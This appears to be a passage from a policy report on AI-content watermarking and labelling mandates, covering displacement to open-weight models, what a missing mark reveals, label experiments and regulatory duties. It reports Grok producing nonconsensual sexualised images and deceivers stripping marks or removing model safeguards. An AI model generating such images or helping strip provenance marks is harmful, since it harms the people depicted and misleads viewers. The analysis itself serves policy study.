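CopyCop, a covert Russian network that runs fake news websites, is closer to a real example of switching from a hosted generator to an open-weight one. In May 2024, The Next Web (2024) reported that analysts at the security company Recorded Future believed the network was using OpenAI's technology. By September 2025, Recorded Future judged in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network was very likely running modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 models on its own servers. Russian military intelligence had reportedly helped pay for them.

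Some of the evidence came from the network's own carelessness. Its websites published articles that still contained remarks from the model, including its knowledge cutoff date, which roughly matched that of a Llama model. John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, also let a French television crew film code that ran a local model.

The network's output doesn't appear to have fallen. Recorded Future found 120 new CopyCop websites in three days of May 2024 and at least 300 in the first nine months of 2025. Website counts are a crude measure of propaganda, since most of the sites may have had few readers. An early study put the network's output at more than 19,000 articles a month, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, but there is no later figure for comparison.

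CopyCop can't have left OpenAI to escape a text watermark, because OpenAI didn't use one. Dougan complained about what the models wrote. In January 2025 he told an audience in Moscow that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and that Russia needed to train some without Western bias.

Switching to an open-weight model made CopyCop's deception easier to spot. Recorded Future points out that removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions, and some of CopyCop's articles included model output requesting clarification. This is weak support for the hope that a mandate would leave deceivers in a smaller, more visible group, because CopyCop used small models that are now old, and a more careful operator would have read the articles before publishing them.

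### Why many people stay with hosted tools

The convenience of hosted tools may matter more than anything else to casual abusers. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making and sharing a sexual fake used to take several steps, while Grok combined them in a single public exchange on X.

X restricted the feature in January 2026, but the abuse continued. Fontana and colleagues analysed about 50,000 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had produced an image. They estimate that 3 per cent of these conversations led to a sexualised image of a real person without consent. Nobody has published a comparable rate for the weeks before the restrictions, so how far the total fell and how many users went elsewhere are unknown. But some users kept misusing Grok, a hosted tool, after the restrictions made that harder.

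Even on 4chan, where users generally prefer to run models themselves, Grok accounted for 12.9 per cent of the model mentions that Medeiros and colleagues counted, slightly more than Stable Diffusion. People can mention a tool without using it, but hosted services evidently interest skilled users too.

Most people who want these images seem unable to make them. In the 4chan threads that Medeiros and colleagues studied, only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one in reply. Their software probably missed some replies, but the gap is still very large. On Reddit, where users tend to have less technical skill, people promoted 54 commercial apps that make the images for them. One of the most popular apps changed its terms in October 2025 so that it could cancel users' credits, and people then promoted it far less. Some users moved from it to other hosted apps.

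People who lack the skill can learn it, however. Of 172 named 4chan users who shared generated images, 71 had first appeared in another role, usually just chatting. Before they began sharing images, 40 of those 71 had exchanged posts with someone who offered technical guidance. Named users wrote fewer than 5 per cent of posts, so they may not be typical. People who seek advice may also already intend to learn.

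Hardware also limits who can switch. According to Cui and colleagues, a typical open-weight video model needs about three times as much graphics memory as an older image model, so many users can't run one. Yet such models probably made most of the videos in their collection. One reason is that people without suitable hardware can ask someone who has it to make videos for them, and the most prolific producer in the collection made 780 items. If a mandate stopped 99 out of 100 people from making fakes but the last one took requests from the rest, the number of fakes might not fall much.

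Others can rent the hardware. Wang and colleagues found that two companies hosted 3,930 of the harmful models in their study, so customers could use them without downloading anything. These hosts could mark every picture, which makes them easier to regulate than people running models at home. If they don't comply, they could also become the most convenient option for people who want unmarked pictures.

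Quality is a weaker reason to stay with marked generators than it was, since open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones. For sexual images, quality can even be a reason to leave, because a downloadable model adapted for the purpose may give an abuser better results than a more capable general-purpose model that refuses the request.

### Escaping a filter is different from escaping a mark

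All else being equal, marking pictures should drive fewer people away from a generator than filtering requests does. When a filter blocks a request, the user has to get around the filter, find another generator or give up. A mark only adds information about the picture's origin, so the user still gets the picture and can also strip the mark or post the picture where nobody checks.

| Case | What people were probably avoiding | Where they went | Did total misuse fall? |
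|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai's rule changes | Removal of models | Other sites with open-weight models | Unknown, since researchers counted models |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act and closure of MrDeepfakes | Prosecution and the loss of a place to share | Possibly other forums | Not on the three forums studied |
| Restrictions on Grok | Refusals and payment | Unknown | Unknown, for lack of an earlier rate |
| One app's change of terms | Loss of credits | Some went to other paid apps | Unknown, though promotion of that app fell |
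| CopyCop | Refusals and political bias | Its own servers | Apparently not |
| Forums for child abuse material | Being identified | Open-weight models | Unknown |

Nobody in this table is known to have switched generators to avoid a mark. How much these cases help predict the effect of marks depends on the goal of the person making the fake.

A sexual image can humiliate someone even if everyone knows it is fake. Grok posted its pictures from its own account, so viewers could see that an AI had made them, and people kept requesting them. An "AI-generated" label gives these users little reason to give up a convenient tool. Filters have also already pushed many of them to open-weight models, so fewer are left who might switch because of a marking rule. The mandate will probably not increase or reduce this kind of abuse much, except where platforms use the marks to find and remove images.

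People who make child abuse material worry about being identified, and marks could add to that worry. A mark that names only the generator wouldn't identify its user, but the company running the generator might match the picture to its own records or give each customer a separate watermark. Offenders who already avoid hosted tools because the companies keep records would have another reason to avoid them.

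Fraudsters and political deceivers need people to believe what they see, so a visible warning can ruin a fake. They have also had less trouble with filters, and more of them may still be using hosted generators. They therefore have the most reason to switch generators to avoid marks, but researchers know the least about their movements. They may not respond as the users of Civitai or MrDeepfakes did.

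There is little evidence yet from after the EU's marking rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. The data on model-sharing sites end in May, and the Grok and 4chan data end in March. The generators behind the deepfakes can't be identified from the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined in September. Some Claude users said they had left because of its watermark, but they were mostly annoyed customers, not people known to have deceived anyone.

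A better test would start with fakes that fact-checkers and fraud investigators had confirmed, some from before August 2026 and some from after 2 December, when the grace period for older systems ended. Researchers could estimate which generator made each one, as Cui and colleagues did for sexual images. If the number of fakes from hosted generators decreased and the number from open-weight models increased by about as much, that would suggest displacement. If there were no matching increase, some deceivers would probably have given up. Open-weight models are also improving, which could attract deceivers even without a mandate, so researchers would need to compare countries with and without marking rules.

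## What can a reader infer from a missing mark?

A reader usually has to decide whether to believe a single picture, such as an unmarked image of a minister taking a bribe. It could have come from a camera, an open-weight model, or a hosted generator whose mark was later lost.

How much the missing mark reveals depends on two numbers. Let *p* be the share of all pictures that are AI-made, and *m* the marking rate, the share of those that still carry a detectable mark. If detectors never flag a real photograph by mistake, then

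chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + 1 − *p*]

Suppose half of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and 90 per cent of those carry a mark. The unmarked pictures are then 500 real ones and 50 AI-made ones, so an unmarked picture has a 9 per cent chance of being AI-made. If only half of the AI-made pictures carry a mark, the chance is 33 per cent.

| AI share of all pictures | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-made, if 50% of AI pictures are marked | The same, if 90% are marked |
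|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% |

Hof argues that a system can work only if people have good reason to expect a mark on the large majority of AI content. Even that may not be enough. In the bottom row, 90 per cent of AI pictures are marked, but the feed is so full of them that an unmarked picture could be almost as likely to be AI-made as real.

Text is harder to judge, partly because each detector looks for only one company's watermark. Delbianco and colleagues point out that a negative result therefore doesn't establish human authorship. If one company's model writes a fifth of all AI text and its detector catches 57 per cent of those passages, *m* for that detector is only 11 per cent. After a negative result, a reader who had put the chance that a passage was AI-written at 50 per cent should lower it only to 47 per cent.

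### Deceivers have a marking rate of their own

Deceivers avoid marks, so the average marking rate is the wrong rate for judging a suspicious picture. In the next example, which uses invented figures, 90 per cent of ordinary AI images carry a mark but only 10 per cent of deceptive ones do.

| Type of image | Total | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary AI images | 4,900 | 4,410 | 490 |
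| Deceptive AI images | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 4,420 | 5,580 |

Of the 5,580 unmarked images, 90 (1.6 per cent) are deceptive, compared with 1 per cent of all 10,000 images, so a missing mark is almost no evidence of deceit. Even if every ordinary AI image carried a mark, only 1.8 per cent of unmarked images would be deceptive, because nearly all the others would be real photographs.

A missing mark is also poor evidence of honesty. Suppose a reader thinks the bribery picture is equally likely to be a real photograph or a deliberate fake. In this example, only 10 per cent of deliberate fakes carry a mark, so finding no mark lowers the chance of a fake from 50 per cent to 47 per cent. A reader who has heard that 90 per cent of all AI images carry marks might apply that figure to deliberate fakes and wrongly conclude that the chance has dropped to 9 per cent.

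A reader can infer more from a missing mark after ruling out real photographs. Of the 580 unmarked AI images, 90 (15.5 per cent) are deceptive, compared with 2 per cent of all AI images. If 99 per cent of ordinary AI images were marked, only 49 would lack a mark, and 65 per cent of unmarked AI images would be deceptive. A mandate could therefore separate deceivers from other AI users quite effectively, but only for investigators who can recognise AI content without a mark.

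### How well can investigators recognise unmarked AI content?

They need a classifier for this. Suppose one catches 95 per cent of AI images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real photographs. Applied to the 5,580 unmarked images, it would flag 551 AI images, about 86 of them deceptive, and 250 real photographs. Investigators would find about one deceptive image in every nine flagged images they examined, instead of one in every 62 unmarked images. With a classifier that catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, they would have to examine about 30 flagged images to find a deceptive one.

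The better of these two classifiers performs about as well as Young and colleagues estimate Microsoft's in-house tools do in favourable conditions. Images from the unmarked fringe are harder to detect, because the fringe includes thousands of modified models and deceivers can test a picture against public classifiers before they post it. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) describe unfamiliar models and deliberately altered images as continuing problems for detection. They also found no clear evidence that social media platforms used such classifiers.

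Fact-checkers do use AI-detection classifiers, usually with other evidence. In October 2026 someone posted on Instagram an AI-generated video of the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing, with notices that it was AI. Twelve days later an account on X shared it with the words "this isn't AI". Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that one classifier rated the video 87.5 per cent likely to be AI-generated and another up to 99 per cent. Lead Stories could also point to the original post with its notices, but there would be no such post if someone had made the video at home to deceive people.

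Classifiers for text face a theoretical limit as well. Delbianco and colleagues cite a result by Sadasivan and colleagues, who measured how far human and machine writing differ by a number *d*, the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any classifier,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + *d* − *d*²/2

AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. If *d* is 0.5, the best possible classifier reaches 0.875. If models improve until *d* is 0.1, no classifier can exceed 0.595. Longer passages usually make *d* larger, so the limit matters most for short posts and comments.

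Delbianco and colleagues cite research in which general AI-text classifiers made far more errors on writing by non-native English speakers than on writing by native speakers. An investigator who relied on such a classifier would therefore suspect many honest people who write in a second language.

### What warnings on some headlines do to the others

Most readers will only see labels on some posts and none on others, and may draw their own conclusions about the unlabelled ones.

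*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with warnings from fact-checkers. It begins with a model of a rational reader who sees a headline without a warning and doesn't know whether fact-checkers approved it or never looked at it. As long as there is some chance that they checked it, and they are right more often than wrong, the missing warning should make the reader trust the headline a little more. If fact-checkers never make mistakes, the calculation is the same as the one for unmarked pictures, with false headlines in place of AI images and the chance of a check in place of the marking rate. The inference is therefore reasonable, but readers go wrong when they overestimate the share of headlines that fact-checkers check.

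In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without the tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These changes were small, but the increase for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the drop for tagged ones. Of the participants who were asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5 per cent answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

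In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would share. Those who saw no stamps were willing to share 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. Others saw a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines, and they were willing to share 16.1 per cent of the stamped ones but 36.2 per cent of the unstamped false ones.

Overall, the stamps still reduced willingness to share false headlines, to about 21 per cent. But if both effects had stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about 32 per cent of false headlines would have increased total sharing. In practice, the increase in sharing of unstamped false headlines would probably shrink as stamps became rarer, because readers would have less reason to infer anything from a missing one.

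For a third group, Pennycook and colleagues also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE". This group was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps. The equivalent for pictures would be certifying authentic ones.

### Do AI labels have the same effect?

Readers can infer less from an AI label than from a "FALSE" stamp, because the label indicates only how someone made a picture, not whether the accompanying claim is true. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that several kinds of label made people less likely to believe misleading AI-generated images. The study used only such images, so it couldn't show how labels affect belief in real photographs.

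Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI images. Some participants saw labels on three of the six AI images. The researchers asked everyone whether the event in each picture had really happened.

An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a picture by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels on other pictures raised belief in unlabelled ones by about 2 points, or 0.057 standard deviations. The increase was clearest for real photographs, which readers were right to believe. For unlabelled AI images it was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

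The net effect of labelling also depends on coverage. Suppose platforms label 10 per cent of deceptive images, each label lowers belief by 9 points, and belief in the other 90 per cent rises by 1 point. The two effects almost cancel out. If platforms label a third, the share of deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found with a label in September 2026, average belief falls by a little over 2 points. Labelling therefore still seems to help slightly at today's coverage. This calculation assumes the effects would be the same in a real feed as in a survey with labels on half the AI images.

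Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested whether people believed the claims in posts. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts that paired true or false claims with real photographs or AI images. People rejected 84.9 per cent of false claims with AI images when the images were labelled, compared with 82.1 per cent when they were not. But labels also made people more likely to believe false claims with real photographs and less likely to believe true claims with AI images.

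Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for judging the claim. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 means guessing, a drop that was barely statistically significant. The same shortcut can make an old photograph with a false caption more believable, and no marking rule would cover that photograph because no generator was involved.

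Participants were also suspicious of the labels they relied on. In the group where every AI image was correctly labelled, 67 per cent reported seeing unlabelled AI images. Even so, about three-quarters of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, the largest study, supports the main concern. In its two experiments with 11,044 people, labelling only some AI content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true. In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found that labels had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images. Their analysis suggests that labels had two opposing effects, making people more inclined to assume that an unlabelled image was authentic but also more sceptical of images in general.

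These experiments show that partial labelling can make unlabelled images more believable, usually by a small amount. In the earlier example with 1,000 deceptive items, each unmarked fake had to do 83 per cent more harm to cancel out the mandate's benefits, or about 16 per cent more if switching was easy. In the headline experiment, people were about a fifth more willing to share false headlines that had escaped a stamp. An increase of that size would be enough to cancel out the benefits if switching was easy, but not otherwise. The increases researchers have measured for AI labels look much smaller. But participants saw only a dozen or two posts in about ten minutes, and people who live with labels for years may come to trust them more, or stop noticing them.

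### When real evidence is called fake

The scepticism that Sanderson and colleagues found can help people discredit real evidence. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. Because convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. Suspicion alone can also have serious effects. In Gabon, according to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), an allegation that a video of the president was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup.

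Schiff and colleagues tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses in which the politicians called the stories fake. In some responses the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in others the politician blamed opponents and urged supporters to rally.

When participants had read about the scandal, both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did. They mostly failed when participants had watched a video of it, although in one study the appeal to supporters still worked. In a further experiment, a fact-check could remove the politician's gain. The false claims didn't reduce people's trust in the media generally.

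The finding that video held up is reassuring, but the study came out in February 2024. Generated video has improved greatly since then, so people may now be more likely to believe a claim that a video is AI. *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026) describes genuine videos that people have dismissed as AI, including ones about Tesla and the Israeli politician Benjamin Netanyahu.

Sometimes outsiders can't tell whether such a claim is a lie. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that he didn't identify the images. He may well have been right about some of them, but such a vague claim also casts doubt on the real footage.

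A mandate that covered nearly all generators would make it harder for a liar to dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated. If 90 per cent of deliberate fakes carried a mark, the minister in the bribery picture would have to explain why this one didn't. When some open-weight models don't comply, the minister can simply say the faker used one of them. The missing mark is then almost no evidence that the photograph is genuine. A signed record from the camera would be much better evidence. A dishonest minister could also have someone forge an AI mark on the real picture, which would seem to support the denial.

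### Do marks stigmatise honest users?

Marks can also harm people who have nothing to hide. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that a watermark reduces every use of AI to a yes-or-no answer. He expects people who dislike AI to use detectors to accuse writers of cheating, and he thinks the danger from deepfakes is overstated. Marks would then mainly harm people who use AI responsibly.

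Partial coverage strengthens the objection. In the example with 10,000 images, 10 of the 4,420 marked images were deceptive, or 0.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent of the unmarked ones. Most people who leave marks in place have no reason to remove them, so a viewer who treats a mark as a sign of dishonesty would be more suspicious of the images less likely to be deceptive.

Studies have also found that labels lower people's opinion of accurate work. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found this for true claims with AI pictures. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made an article seem less accurate to a representative sample of UK adults, though it had few wider effects. In an experiment by Lin and Zhang (2026) with 433 people, disclosing the use of AI made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible.

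The loss of trust caused by an AI label may depend on whether people think they are looking at a mixture of human and AI content, which is what most people's feeds contain. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which everyone read the same human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed the set included both human and AI profiles.

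Other evidence suggests that the stigma has limits. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written messages on 1,601 Americans. When a label named AI as the author, 92 per cent of participants believed it, but the messages were about as persuasive as they were without the label. Campaigners who disclose their use of AI may therefore lose little influence, but labels may also do little to weaken propaganda.

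It also matters who can see the mark. Most users' marks stay hidden unless someone runs a detector, and Anthropic limits access to its text detector, which prevents most casual accusations. A newsroom or business with access could still misread a positive result. Delbianco and colleagues stress that a positive result doesn't show who submitted, edited or endorsed a text.

Accusations would also continue without watermarks, because suspicious teachers and editors already use classifiers. A watermark detector with a low false-alarm rate should wrongly flag fewer people who never used AI, including non-native speakers. It helps less with people who used AI modestly and legitimately. Masnick points to a five-point scale for rating how much AI someone used, but it depends on people describing their own work honestly.

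## What can regulators do about generators that stay outside?

Readers can infer less from a missing mark when more generators leave marks out. Regulators can try to reduce the number of such generators, or make that number matter less. Several companies often play a part in bringing an unmarked picture to a reader. A developer trains the model, a repository offers the weights for download, a host may run them for customers, and a social platform displays the result. Lawmakers have begun to impose duties on most of these companies, and also on camera makers, which play no part in AI generation.

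| Who must act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts of open-weight models | EU: mark output like any other provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Signatories of the EU's Code | Make their watermark detectors work together | 2 February 2027 |
| Model repositories | California: don't knowingly offer generators that add no marks | 1 January 2027 |
| App stores | China: check an app's labelling before listing it | 1 September 2025 |
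| Social platforms | China: look for marks and flag suspected AI content | 1 September 2025 |
| Social platforms | California: read, show and keep provenance records | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers and professional users of "nudification" systems | EU: outright ban | 2 December 2026 |
| Camera and phone makers | California: sign photographs by default | 1 January 2028 |

### Companies that host open-weight models

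Of the sources of unmarked content, companies that run open-weight models for customers are the easiest to regulate, because they can mark everything they serve. EU law already covers most of them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company also becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies another developer's generator, for instance by training it on new data, and puts it into service under its own name. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), a host may rely on marks that the model's developer supplies but remains responsible for them, so many companies will need help from their vendors. A host that downloaded its weights from a public repository may have no vendor. It can still run finished images through a watermark encoder, but for text it has to build the watermark into its own software and manage a key.

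Some hosts may argue that the AI Act's marking duty does not apply to them. Article 50 imposes that duty only on providers of systems, and Recital 97 lists programming interfaces among the ways of placing a *model* on the market. A host that sells developers only interface access to a model could therefore claim that its customers, who build the apps, are the providers of the systems. A regulator might not accept this, but it could take a court case to settle the question.

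Even if every host complied, someone would still have to find the marks. In Hof's example, a hundred hosts run the same model, each with its own key. If a newsroom sends an unmarked paragraph to all hundred detectors, and each wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked text, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, each detector could wrongly flag only about one unmarked passage in 10,000. If detector scores follow a bell curve, the detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested would then catch about 5 per cent of marked 200-token passages instead of 39 per cent.

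The hosts could share one key instead, so one check would be enough. But if each host had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the key in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would again be 63 per cent, and a single leak would make every host's marks unreliable.

The EU's Code gives signatories four ways to make their detectors work together, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) sets out:

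- a standard interface that routes each query to the right detector
- a "signpost" in the content that anyone can read and that names the detector to use
- a shared detection service run by a group of signatories and open to others
- any other solution that works about as well

With a signpost, the newsroom runs only one detector, so false alarms from many detectors don't add up. Signposts suit pictures and video better than plain text, which can carry one only in another watermark. A shared service can check text without revealing one host's key to another. But somebody has to run and fund the service, decide which hosts may join, and respond when a key leaks, so Hof thinks even willing hosts need common institutions.

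The February deadline binds only signatories to the Code. Hugging Face, which lets visitors run many open models in a browser, isn't among the 103 provider signatories on the European Commission's list. The Act itself requires marks to be interoperable where technically feasible, but a host that hasn't signed the Code can argue with each national authority about what this requirement means.

California tries to regulate hosts through the developers whose models they use. It rewrote its AI Transparency Act on 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the original took effect. The new version no longer exempts generators with fewer than a million monthly users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It also drops the requirement to offer users a visible label, and replaces the rule that a developer must revoke the licence of anyone who disables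 the provenance marks.

Under the new rule, whose text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, if a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified its generator so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to fix the generator or stop using it, and must report back. If the licensee doesn't report back, or admits to doing neither, the developer must report the licensee to the state's Attorney General.

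This is third-party reporting, since the authority learns about a host from someone else. But an employer must report every wage it pays, while the developer must report only what it knows. The Act explicitly exempts the developer from investigating, so a developer that never looks will have nothing to report.

Klyman and DiResta's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations describes "fingerprints", secret keys that developers plant in a language model so they can recognise it even after someone has fine-tuned it. A similar technique for image models could make it easier for a developer to identify a host that had stripped the marks, but the Act gives developers no reason to try.

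Regulating hosts is worthwhile mainly because it makes switching to unmarked generators harder. In the earlier example with 1,000 deceptive items, the makers of 245 items switched. Suppose 100 of those 245 items came from hosts that ignored the law, and all of those hosts then began to mark. If the makers responded in the same proportions as before, 40 of the 100 items would carry a mark, 25 would never be made, and 35 would come from models run at home. The number of unmarked deceptive items would fall from 545 to 480. A host that refused to comply and operated from a country with no mandate would undo some of this reduction, and might gain customers from hosts that do comply. Regulating hosts does not affect someone who already runs the model on their own PC.

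### Repositories, app stores and payment firms

From 1 January 2027, California will also regulate websites that distribute open-weight models. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) forbids any site that offers weights or source code for download from knowingly making available a generator that doesn't add the required hidden marks. The rule covers image, video and audio generators and applies to sites of any size.

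When the legislature passed this rule, it covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. That threshold is gone, and the rule now covers almost any public generator. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an August analysis of the bill, lists Hugging Face, GitHub, university mirrors and a project's own release page among the affected sites. It predicts that the sites' lawyers will prefer a crude solution, such as blocking Californians, filtering uploads, or demanding a promise from everyone who posts a model.

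The rule also seems to apply to models released before 2027. The legislature limited the duty on camera makers to devices first produced for sale in 2028 or later, but gave repositories no similar exception for older models. A strict reading would require a site to take down many of the most widely used image models, or at least hide them from Californians.

The law applies only to repositories that "knowingly" offer models that don't mark their output. A repository that never tests its models can claim ignorance, which gives it a reason not to test them. That claim would be hard to defend for a model like FLUX.2 [klein], whose documentation page contains a script that saves unmarked pictures. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, but the clause that counts each day as a new violation doesn't mention repositories. If a court counted each model once, a site that knowingly offered 1,000 models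 that don't mark their output might owe $5 million.

It is also unclear how an open-weight model could comply. California's statute requires developers to add marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible, but anyone with the weights can train or edit a mark away. The Build concludes that either the feasibility clause cancels the duty for open weights or California has made it illegal to publish them, and that the statute doesn't specify which.

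The Act also requires each mark to give the time of creation and a unique identifier, directly or through a link. The marks that researchers have built into image models' weights carry the same short message in every picture, so they can identify the model but not the individual picture or when it was made. Only separate code can add those details, and a home user can delete that code. A court that took feasibility seriously might accept a fixed mark in the weights as the best a developer can do. That would be sensible, but the Act doesn't guarantee that a court would rule this way.

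Removing models from a popular site makes them harder to find, as users complained after Civitai's ban. But copies remain elsewhere, and nobody has shown that removal reduces the number of pictures generated. A removal rule would probably affect casual users most, because they download whatever is most prominent on the biggest site.

App stores are a narrower point of control. China's labelling measures require them to ask, before listing an app, whether it generates AI content, and if so to check the developer's labelling materials. This suits phone apps, which most people install from one or two stores. It doesn't cover websites or desktop software, and a store that checks paperwork may not notice if an app later stops marking its output.

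None of these laws requires payment companies to check for marks, though a regulator could add that requirement. The US tax law FATCA set a precedent by threatening foreign banks' income from the United States to get them to report. A host that lost access to card payments for refusing to mark would face similar pressure wherever it was based. This approach can work, but it has limits. The loss of one supplier closed MrDeepfakes but didn't reduce activity on the other forums that researchers followed.

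Payment companies are also poor judges of AI law. A card company earns little from any one small host and could lose a lot in a scandal, so it has an incentive to drop a lawful service on suspicion, and the service may have nobody to appeal to. Payment companies also can't block free downloads, because no payment is involved.

### Social platforms

Regulators cannot control a model that someone runs at home, but many of the pictures it makes end up on a large platform. Platform rules are therefore the only rules discussed here that routinely deal with home-made fakes.

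California's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to platforms with more than two million monthly users. They cover social networks, search engines, file-sharing sites and messaging services that can reach over 100 people at once. These platforms must look for provenance data in any widely adopted standard format, tell users about it clearly and let them inspect it. They may not knowingly remove it if they can avoid it.

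The ban on stripping provenance records may matter most. In the earlier estimate for images, 80 per cent of marks survived and the overall marking rate was 60 per cent. If platforms stopped removing records and survival rose to 95 per cent, the overall rate would reach 71 per cent, even if open-weight models did not change.

The rules have a gap, however. The Build notes that C2PA is in practice the only standard that fits the Act's definition of provenance data. A platform could therefore comply while ignoring the watermark in a screenshot that had lost its signed record. It also has no duty to act on a picture with no record, which is what a home user uploads.

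China requires more of platforms, which must check uploads for hidden labels and flag content as suspected AI when there is other evidence that AI generated it. The flagging duty is the only one of its kind that covers the output of a model run at home, and its effectiveness depends on how well platforms can recognise such output.

Suppose a platform receives a million pictures without marks, of which 50,000 are AI-made. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the AI pictures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real ones would flag 47,500 of each. If it caught 70 per cent and wrongly flagged 30 per cent, about eight in nine of the flagged pictures would be real. A "suspected AI" label on genuine footage of a crime would help the person who committed it to deny it. Independent measurements of how often Chinese platforms mislabel genuine content are hard to find.

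The EU has placed few provenance duties on platforms. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a platform that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer and has no duties under the AI Act, though it is "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. The Commission notes that other laws still apply. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, lists prominent marking of deep fakes among the measures that the largest platforms may need to take against serious risks. This is weaker than a duty to mark deep fakes, because a platform can argue that it has dealt with the risk in another way.

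The EU requires thousands of companies to mark AI-generated content but lets platforms, which are best placed to read the marks, remove them. Ecuador's tax authority similarly collected data on companies' sales for years but rarely compared them with tax returns. A rule against removing marks would cost platforms little, since they already process every upload, and California's version limits the privacy risk by exempting data that could identify the user.

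Even a perfect platform rule would miss a good deal of fraud. A cloned voice on a phone call never goes through a platform, and neither does a fake receipt that an employee emails to the accounts department.

### Banning the harm whether or not there is a mark

Marking does not prevent the harm from some kinds of misuse. A sexual image humiliates the person in it even with a label, so the EU now bans the systems that make such images. Jarovsky quotes the new provisions, which cover realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent, and child sexual abuse material.

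The ban covers a provider in two situations. In the first, the system is intended to make this material, as with an app that advertises that it undresses people. In the second, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", producing it requires no significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An ordinary image editor inside a social network could fall into the second situation if its filters were poor.

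It is harder to tell whether the ban covers open-weight models. It applies to systems released under open-source licences, but a file of weights alone may not count as a system. Many general-purpose models also produce convincing images of this kind only after someone adds a small adapted model, which takes skill to train but only a few minutes to download. If regulators treat that addition as a significant technical change, the provider of the original system is not responsible for the result. If they don't, providers will be responsible for a very large number of add-ons made by other people.

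The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the lower of the two applies, so an undressing app with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Authorities can also order a system off the market, which is probably the more serious threat to a business like that.

The ban took effect only on 2 December, so there are no results yet. It could help because much of the demand has gone through websites and apps. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a lawsuit alleging that people visited nudification sites more than 200 million times in the first six months of 2024. Many of those visitors couldn't have installed a model. But America's TAKE IT DOWN Act didn't visibly reduce the number of such images on the forums that researchers followed.

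A professional user breaks the EU ban by using a system to make this material. The definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so the ban probably doesn't bind someone who does the same thing at home. A criminal law against publishing these images can apply to that person, whatever software made them, but the police still have to find the person responsible, and an unmarked file contains few clues.

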